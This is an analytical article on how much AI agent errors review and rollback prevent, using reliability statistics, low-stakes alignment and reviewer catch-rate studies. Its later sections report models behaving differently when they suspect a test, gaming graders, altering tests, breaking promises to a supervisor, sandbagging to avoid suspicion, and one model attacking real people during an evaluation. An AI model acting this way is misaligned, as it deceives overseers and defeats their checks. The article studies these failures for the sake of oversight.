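Database engineers faced a version of this problem decades before AI agents. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can keep shorter ones waiting for data it has locked. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a *saga*. Each short transaction finishes by itself, and other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or *compensating transactions* make up for the steps that were completed.

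Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this pattern to agents and illustrate it with a trip from San Francisco to Germany. The saga has five steps:

1. Book the flight to Berlin.
2. Book a hotel in Berlin.
3. Book the train to Cologne.
4. Book a hotel in Cologne.
5. Book the flight home.

Each booking is a transaction T with a matching cancellation C. If every booking succeeds, the software just runs T₁ to T₅. But if the hotel in Cologne is full, T₄ fails, and the software runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ to cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight. T₄ never went through, so it needs no cancellation. The software cancels in reverse order because later bookings depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

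The traveller ends up with no bookings, as before, but may have lost a cancellation fee. Other people may also have acted on the bookings before they were cancelled. The Berlin hotel might have turned away another guest, who won't necessarily return when the room becomes free. So a saga compensates for its steps but doesn't restore the earlier state exactly.

A saga also needs something to trigger the cancellations. A full hotel produces an error that software can detect, but if the agent misreads the request and books the wrong week, all five bookings succeed and no cancellation runs. Someone then has to notice the mistake. If the traveller notices it only at the airport, the cancellation deadlines will probably have passed.

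### Rollback for agents

An agent that loses track of what it has done can't compensate for it. Chang and Geng show this with a planning problem in which friends must reach a wedding by 3 pm. One of them, Pat, drives to the airport to collect two others and arrives at 12:40. At 1 pm the model receives an alert that an accident has tripled travel times around the airport, and it has to revise the schedule. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which Pat sets off for the airport at 1:05, as if the earlier drive had never happened. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but left the journey times unchanged.

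SagaLLM therefore keeps a record, outside the model, of every completed action, the reasons for it, what depends on it and how to reverse it. Separate agents check new plans against this record. Chang and Geng report that it handled the alert correctly where the models alone had trouble. But they tested it on only four planning problems, two of which were variations on the other two, and gave no success rates. The problems involved schedules for imaginary people, so the results don't show how well an agent would cancel real bookings.

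Better evidence comes from cloud computing, where companies run services on large groups of machines and engineers repair them when they fail. *STRATUS* describes a team of agents that detects a fault, diagnoses it and tries to fix it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises its undo mechanism. The system groups each attempted repair into a limited transaction and saves the starting state, and an "undo agent" lists the actions taken. The system uses a numerical measure of how badly the service is failing to decide whether to keep the repair. If it rejects the repair, the undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest, and the system can then try something else.

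*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, reports that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. This result measures successful repairs rather than harm prevented, and the undo mechanism was only one part of the design. Cloud repair is also unusually well suited to undoing changes, because software can measure whether a service is working and the company owns the settings that the agent changes. Neither is true of an email to a customer. Even in the cloud, a bad repair can interrupt the service for a few minutes, and undoing the repair doesn't reverse that interruption.

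Before an agent acts, POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system, checks whether the action can be undone. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down what would reverse the change and assigns a weight w between 0 and 1, depending on how confident they are in the answer. A tool with an exact inverse scores w. A tool that allows only compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.80.

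Suppose an agent proposes three changes. The first two have exact inverses and score 1.00 and 0.99. The third allows only compensation, with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.20, so it scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The whole sequence scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest scored lower than before. For the retailer, most average scores fell, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked the retailer's returns and exchanges, which may well have been what the customers had asked for.

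Judging reversibility may not have produced even the airline gains. Kang and colleagues also ran a cut-down version that blocked nearly every change an agent proposed. With one of the weaker models, it raised the airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Perhaps weak models do better when something stops them from changing bookings. The researchers also caution that task scores don't measure prevented harm. The retail results suggest that irreversibility is a better reason to ask someone than to refuse outright, since a customer who wants a refund wants it to be final.

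### How much of a task an agent can take back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a single number for how easily an agent can change course during a task. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation and those that are irreversible. The *reversibility ratio* ρ of a task is the share of its tools in the two easiest classes:

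ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) ÷ all tools available for the task

One test task is planning an event, for which the agent has 12 tools. Two search for venues and caterers and change nothing. Three draft a plan, a budget and a guest list, and have exact inverses. Five have effects that can only be compensated for: sending a proposal, booking the venue, ordering the catering, sending invitations and sending a reminder. The last two, paying the deposit and making the final payment, are irreversible. The share of tools that change nothing or have exact inverses is therefore (2 + 3) ÷ 12, or about 0.42.

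Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4. The disagreement doesn't affect the ratio, which counts neither class as easy to undo. As a result, the ratio treats a catering order that can be cancelled for a small fee the same as a payment that can't be recovered.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues state that if an agent takes n actions, on average at least (1 − ρ) × n of them will be costly or impossible to undo. For the 15-step event, this predicts at least 8.75 such actions, but the plan contains only seven. The formula works only if the agent uses the two groups of tools in proportion to their numbers. It can also predict too few such actions, since an agent with 99 search tools and one payment tool has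 a ratio of 0.99 even if most of its actions are payments.

The experiments support the basic idea that irreversible steps limit later corrections. A simulated user changed the request just after the agent had taken an action that conflicted with the new one, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue when the agent had already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest conflicting action, undoes or compensates for it and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. A second model graded the final result from 1 to 5. When every tool had an exact inverse, the method averaged 3.70, close to the 3.89 of an agent that had known the final request from the start. When the share of tools with an exact inverse was 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the method averaged 3.06, 2.84 and 2.92, and the other agent stayed well ahead. Most of the decline came with the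 first tools that lacked an exact inverse, and adding more made little difference.

Across all the tasks, starting from scratch gave results about as good as the selective method's (3.17 against 3.07), but it discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8. Knowing which steps to keep therefore saves a lot of work, though it can't take back a proposal that someone has already read.

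### Earlier measures from reinforcement learning

Before language-model agents, researchers studied reversibility mainly in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A robot learning to insert a peg may need thousands of attempts, and someone has to put the peg back after each one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a system to do the task and also trained a second set of behaviours solely to return everything to the starting position. The system learned to estimate how likely a reset was to succeed from any situation, and it broke off an attempt if the estimate was too low.

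In experiments, the method greatly reduced the number of manual resets and led to fewer actions from which the system couldn't return. It measures whether the system can get back to where it started, and learns this by having the system practise the return. A company can't let an agent practise by sending customers thousands of wrong quotes, and even with practice the agent couldn't learn to make customers forget a wrong quote they had received.

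Restoring the starting state isn't always the right aim. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated restaurant in which a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to cross the room. Some agents that lost points for departing from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because nobody could restore that state once the person had eaten it. Restoring an old version of a file, and so deleting a paragraph that a colleague has since added, is a similar mistake because it treats a change that someone else wanted as damage.

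Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the current state with a *baseline*, meaning the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. Their measure, *relative reachability*, asks how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach than they would have been in the baseline. In symbols:

d(s; b) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline and |S| is the number of possible states. R(b; x) is how easily the agent could reach a state x from the baseline, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully reachable), and R(s; x) is the same from the current state. The formula's result, d, is the average loss of reachability over all possible states, with any gain counted as zero. The agent's reward for the task then falls by d multiplied by a number that sets how heavily side effects count.

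Suppose a room has five places where the agent can stand and two vases, each whole or broken. There are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all 20, since it can break either vase or both. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the ten states in which that vase is whole, so d = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only five states, so d = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the second.

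The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents saved the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken in the baseline. The researchers avoided this by using a baseline in which the agent had skipped only its latest action. With that baseline, relative reachability gave good results in all three of their main tests.

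These were tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation isn't practical in anything more complex. It requires working out how reachable every state is from every other, and simulating what would have happened otherwise. For emails, the result also depends on which states are included. If they cover only the company's mailbox, an agent can send a confidential file, delete the message and receive no penalty, since every state of the mailbox is still reachable. To register the harm, the states would have to include what the recipient now knows and might do with it. The basic formula also gives every state equal weight, so it doesn't account for a leaked diagnosis being more serious than a leaked lunch order. The researchers suggest that people could supply weights.

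Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues tried in 2021 to estimate reversibility without listing states or simulating alternatives. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the program they built, which learns from an agent's past experience whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Vases break but never become whole again, so the program learns that breaking one is probably irreversible. Doors open about as often as they close, so it learns that opening one is probably safe.

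The program learns from pairs of states that occur within a fixed period. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that this hides slower recoveries, and that the method uses one cut-off for all actions, which developers have to retune for each new setting. With messages, the program could easily make the opposite error. If agents in an office often send messages and then delete them, the mailbox returns to its earlier state, and the program would learn that sending is reversible. It would miss a customer cancelling a contract three months after reading one of those messages, because the cancellation happens outside both the mailbox and the fixed period.

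## How much more reliable a model must be as review shrinks

A simple formula gives how often a model can be allowed to go wrong, based on how much harm review stops and how much people can undo. It allows direct comparison between deployments, though it simplifies a good deal and doesn't come from a published source.

### A formula for expected harm

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r) × H

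- N is the number of actions the model takes, for example in a day.
- p is the share of those actions that are harmful.
- c is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful outputs that review stops before they take effect.
- r is the share of the resulting harm that people manage to undo.
- H is the average harm of one harmful action that nobody stops or undoes.

Suppose a company's model handles 10,000 customer requests a day (N) and makes a harmful error in one of every thousand (p = 0.001), or ten a day. Reviewers catch nine of the ten (c = 0.9), and the one they miss does $1,000 of damage (H). The company can undo 80% of that damage (r = 0.8), perhaps by recovering most of a mistaken payment, so the expected harm is $200 a day.

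If the company stops reviewing, all ten harmful outputs take effect and the expected harm rises to $2,000 a day. The model would have to make harmful mistakes a tenth as often (p = 0.0001) to bring the harm back to $200 a day. If nobody can undo the damage either, p would have to fall to 0.00002, a fiftieth of the original rate.

Expected harm in the formula is proportional to the number of errors reviewers miss, so a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 80% doubles the expected harm. Coverage also has a large effect. If reviewers see only a random 12% of outputs and catch 90% of the errors in those, they catch about 11% of all errors. The expected harm is then $1,784 a day, which is not much better than with no review.

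Removing review can also raise N. In Branwen's example, dropping a reviewer who spends a minute on each one-second task makes the process 61 times as fast. If the company used all that speed to take on more work, p would have to fall by a further factor of 61, to about 1.6 in a million, even if actions could still be undone.

A company might decide that $200 a day is the wrong target. If checking an output takes a minute, checking 10,000 takes about 167 hours, which costs about $5,000 at $30 an hour. Dropping review saves that money and adds $1,800 of expected harm, so a company that bears all the harm itself comes out ahead. The case for dropping review looks much weaker if the harm falls on customers, who don't share in the savings.

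### How many clean tests a low rate requires

A company can't read p off the model, so it has to estimate it from trials. If each trial has a chance p of producing a harmful output, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers know this as the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. After n patients without one, researchers can put the upper limit for its rate at 3/n, with 95% confidence.

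By this rule, about 3,000 clean trials support a harmful rate below 0.001. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.001 or higher, a run this clean would happen at most one time in twenty. The table applies the rule to the company in the example.

| Protection | Highest p that keeps expected harm at $200 a day | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Review and undoing | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Review only | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
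| Undoing only | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Neither | 0.00002 | 150,000 |

At 10,000 requests a day, 150,000 trials take 15 days of ordinary work. This doesn't depend on how busy the model is. A model that acts half as often can cause harm in twice the share of its actions for the same daily total, so it needs half as many trials, which take just as long to collect. If actions are neither reviewed nor undone, collecting enough trials takes 3 × H ÷ (accepted harm per day) days, where H is the harm from one mistake. With $200 of accepted harm a day, that is 15 days for a $1,000 mistake and 15,000 days, or 41 years, for a $1 million mistake. Ordinary operation is therefore a practical source of evidence about cheap mistakes but not about very expensive ones.

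To be likely to pass the trials, a model must also fail less often than the target rate. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.00002 has only a 5% chance of getting through 150,000 trials without a failure. For an even chance, its true rate must be less than a quarter of that. A company can tolerate a failure or two if it runs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned control programs, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. At the company's target of 0.00002 and 95% confidence, a single failure would raise the requirement from 150,000 trials to about 237,000.

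A clean record also means little if nobody checked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial searched for side effects before they interpret a report of none. If the company's checks detect 90% of harmful outputs, it needs about 167,000 apparently clean trials instead of 150,000. Extra trials can't make up for checks that never detect a particular kind of harm.

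The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand versions of the same refund request reveal little about how the model handles a cancelled order. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers who report test results at or near zero count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, while Google's Gemini team allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the rule of three, and a reported 0% without a number of trials doesn't establish that there were no failures.

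Harm that takes several steps is harder still to rule out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into stages and try the agent on each stage separately. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only ten attempts. Most coding agents save their work, so they are closer to the second case.

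In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides at different rates of harm. AdvBench, a standard set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, is large enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, which requires 299 clean trials. It is far too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a model with the higher rate would pass all 520 prompts 77% as often as a model with the lower rate. Better-chosen tests can reduce the number of trials needed.

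An attack designed to expose unsafe models can be much more informative. If it would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single unsuccessful attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attack also succeeded against safe models 85% of the time, even five unsuccessful attacks would provide less evidence than that one. These percentages are hypothetical, and it isn't obvious how a company would establish them for its own model.

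*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to far more queries than anyone could test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach to predict how risky the worst query in a deployment will be. If 99.9% of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In one experiment, the researchers used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict risks in the rest, with good results. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of only 309 questions, and a company's customers may well ask for things unlike anything it tested.

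### When a model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, and states that "alignment is not solved". In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

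A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. In its audit, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to check whether this awareness affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

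A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less often when told that its task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one, rather artificial task.

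If the company's model had a similar gap and made harmful mistakes five times as often in use as in tests, 150,000 clean tests would support an upper limit of 0.0001 on its rate of harmful mistakes in use. Without review or a way to undo mistakes, the expected harm could then reach $1,000 a day instead of $200. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because they would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

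Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Test results are therefore not always too favourable, though a company still can't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real.

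A long period of reviewed work avoids part of the problem because the requests are genuine. The model may still behave differently once it detects that nobody checks its work.

### Low-stakes alignment

The formula uses one average figure, H, for every harmful action. That works if a shop's system sometimes sends out excessive refunds, but not if it could ruin the shop with one decision. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this distinction in 2021. A situation has *low stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

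Christiano wanted to separate two parts of the alignment problem. One is finding a good objective to train a model on, and the other is making sure that the model also behaves well in situations it hasn't met in training. When stakes are low, developers can largely leave the second part to retraining. The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the system behaves well from then on.
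- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. By decision t + k, developers can have trained the system on everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T).

Suppose a shop lets a model set one price a day and retrains it with a delay of a week, so k = 7. The worst price can cost the shop $1,000, so ρ = $1,000. If the constant is 1, the target allows a shortfall of about $134,000 over the first year, or $366 per decision. Over ten years it allows $423,000, or $116 per decision. The allowed average shortfall keeps shrinking because √T grows more slowly than T.

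Christiano's argument that training could achieve this is roughly as follows. Each decision has a shortfall, which is how much worse the model's output is than the output an aligned model would give, assuming good behaviour afterwards in both cases. The total shortfall is the sum over all T decisions. Training on the decisions as they arise reduces the shortfall at each one. For *convex* training problems, in which the error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region, there is a proof that the total grows only with √T. The error of a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, doesn't have this shape. Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly but couldn't prove it. Developers also can't calculate the true value of each outcome, which may depend on facts they learn only years later.

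Good conduct on average is enough when ρk is small because the losses from mistakes stay tolerable while the system adapts. If the shop starts selling to a new kind of customer, the model may choose bad prices until someone retrains it. If it makes seven decisions before retraining takes effect, the shop loses at most $7,000. The shop can afford this and learn from it, so nobody has to anticipate every kind of customer.

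When ρk is large, rare failures determine the result. If one wrong price could cost the shop $50 million, the same target allows a shortfall of $6.7 billion in the first year, which is no protection. The model could choose well on all but one day and still bankrupt the shop. Retraining doesn't help because it needs examples of the failure, and the first example could be the one that bankrupts the shop. Developers have to find such failures in advance, which again requires very long series of tests and raises the same doubts about what those tests measure.

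Christiano doesn't mention review or undoing in his definitions, but it is fairly easy to infer that both lower ρ. Since ρ is based on expected value, a reviewer who would stop the $50 million price nine times in ten cuts its expected cost to $5 million. But ρ depends on the worst output, so a reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes and none of the ruinous ones doesn't lower it. A fixed limit, such as software that refuses to change any price by more than 10%, lowers ρ more dependably.

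Fast correction lowers k. Suppose a faulty update to the company's customer-service model raises its harmful share from 0.001 to 0.1. With review and undoing, the expected harm rises to $20,000 a day. The company loses $140,000 if it takes a week to notice and restore the previous version, but about $830 if it takes an hour. Without review or undoing, the week would cost $7 million. Reviewers stop most of the bad outputs and are also likely to notice the sudden increase before customers complain.

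Christiano warned that low stakes don't make a situation safe. Even if safeguards meant that any large change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could still cause a great deal of trouble if people didn't understand what those steps added up to. For example, a purchasing agent might move a company's orders to one supplier a few at a time. A manager could approve every order as sensible and discover two years later that the company has no alternative left. In the model's terms, ρ would be small throughout, but nobody could judge the value of each decision well enough to correct the system.

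One reader said that some people would say this gradual loss of understanding has already happened. Another wondered whether assuming low stakes might encourage training methods that raise the stakes in practice. The second reader also pointed out that the model no longer has to cope with unfamiliar situations in advance, but whoever judges its outputs now has to cope with them. That seems right, and it makes it more important that reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones in new situations.

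A third reader suggested a different simplifying assumption, that the system is trying to achieve the right objective. Christiano replied that nobody could say exactly what this means when several objectives fit the training examples equally well. Low stakes, by contrast, are a property of the problem a system faces. If a training method itself creates high stakes, that counts against the method, and researchers can't assume it away.

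One reader concluded years later that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, and that the main remaining danger was a deceptive system that acts abruptly and irreversibly. That would be good news for deployments with plenty of review. But the conclusion depends on training teaching models to do what people want, and there is evidence that it can instead teach them to do what gets a good score.

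### When reviewers share the model's mistakes

The formula also multiplies averages, which is misleading if the worst errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose nine of the ten harmful outputs each day would cost $100 each and the tenth $9,100. The average is still $1,000. If reviewers catch the nine cheap ones and miss the expensive one, the catch rate is still 90%, but the expected harm is $1,820 a day instead of $200.

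Adding a second reviewer may help less than it appears to. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful outputs for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same ones, for example because both trust a figure that the model got wrong, they still miss 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the same effect in an agent attempting a dangerous task. If each of two steps has a 1% chance of success and the steps are independent, the agent has a 0.01% chance of completing both. If a single hidden condition makes the steps succeed or fail together, the chance is 1%.

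An automated reviewer seems especially likely to share blind spots with the model it checks, at least if both learned from similar data. A better model could cause a similar problem even with human reviewers. Suppose an improved version avoids eight of the ten daily mistakes, and reviewers would have caught all eight. They catch one of the two that remain. The model now makes a fifth as many mistakes, but one a day still takes effect, so the expected harm is still $200. The catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, although the reviewers are no worse at their job. These examples are inferences from the formula, and they give a company reason to remeasure the catch rate whenever it changes the model.

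### When harm has no useful upper limit

For some systems, nobody can give a sensible value for H. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the harmful outputs that get past review causes a permanent loss of $1 billion, and the rest cost $1,000 each, as before. If one harmful output gets through each day, the company would wait 274 years on average for the large loss. Yet the possibility of that loss adds $10,000 a day to the expected harm, 10 times as much as all the ordinary mistakes together. Ten years of records would most likely show an average close to $1,000, with no sign that anything was missing.

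The result also depends almost entirely on two guesses, the chance of the disaster and its size. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate is wrong by nearly as much. A daily average isn't a very useful guide for deaths or for losses that would end the company, because nobody can make up for them on later days. A company can more easily defend a limit on what the system can do than an estimate of how rarely it will do something disastrous.

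Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats when assessing whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe through their use inside the company.

### Models that learn what passes review

Developers also often train language models by reinforcement learning, where a *grader*, usually automated, scores each output to set the reward. The model may learn to do good work or to produce whatever the grader accepts. As long as the grader accepts only good work, these two outcomes look exactly alike.

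Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found a way to tell them apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. The model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its code follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases.

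The researchers applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader over both users and company leaders more often than earlier versions did. When the documents described conflicts between users and company leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training.

They then tested honesty with a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise in 87% of runs. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so in 9%. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what the grader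 was said to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the models' tendency to adopt the grader's supposed coding style. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to alter the tests used to mark their work. The average shift towards the grader's supposed style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

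The evidence comes from only one training run of one older model and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was uneven across tests. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The grader was a program, so the evidence doesn't directly show that a model trained on human approval would learn to please human reviewers in the same way. There is at least one sign that models take possible checks into account. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

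If this happens with approvals, a company can misread its records. In the original example, reviewers reject nine outputs a day (N × p × c). Suppose the company trains the model on their decisions and rejections fall to about one a day. The model may have become ten times more reliable, with p = 0.0001 and the catch rate still at 90%, in which case the expected harm is $20 a day. Or it may produce as many harmful outputs as before but have become better at making them look acceptable, which lowers the catch rate to 9%. The expected harm is then $1,820 a day, with the same number of rejections.

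A company that used the falling number to justify less review could remove that review just when reviewers had stopped noticing most of the harm. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeking model has no clear reason to keep behaving well once nobody grades it, so even accurate approval records may not predict how it acts without review. To distinguish the two explanations, the company could have specialists examine a random sample of approved outputs much more thoroughly, including what happened after they took effect. It would have to keep the findings out of the model's training, or the model could learn to pass that check too.

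## How many errors reviewers catch in code, messages and permission requests

The worked example assumed that reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs. Measured catch rates range from about 5%, for people approving an agent's commands late in a long session, to nearly 90%, for people correcting medical notes. The length of the review window explains little of this difference. Reviewers at an approval gate can take as long as they like, but they may still approve a request after one second.

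### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic published the largest of these measurements on August 7, 2026, a week before automated review became the default in Claude Code. The company designed the comparison itself and used it to justify the change.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

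Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The testers and the program tended to miss the same commands. Both stopped 137, the program alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped six, and 110 got past both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the program missed, rather than six. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the program's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

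The test may understate how careful programmers are with their own work, since the participants had nothing to lose. But it may also overstate how many mistakes programmers catch, since the participants knew they were being watched and the commands were clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes, like the $500 refund limit, are harder to see.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when each tester saw the command, the late group may have included more people who click through requests quickly.

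The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have caught all of them. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for this test. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated reviewer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action, so the reviewer evidently lets most work through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how clearly the user had requested the actions that caused it. By these grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review involved harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may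 have kept manual approval for riskier work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. It is more worrying given that people in the experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands.

### When users write the rules

Reviewers caught a much higher share of errors in a test with less technical requests. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

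Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of each action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant.
- **Users' own rules.** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories went ahead automatically.

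| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

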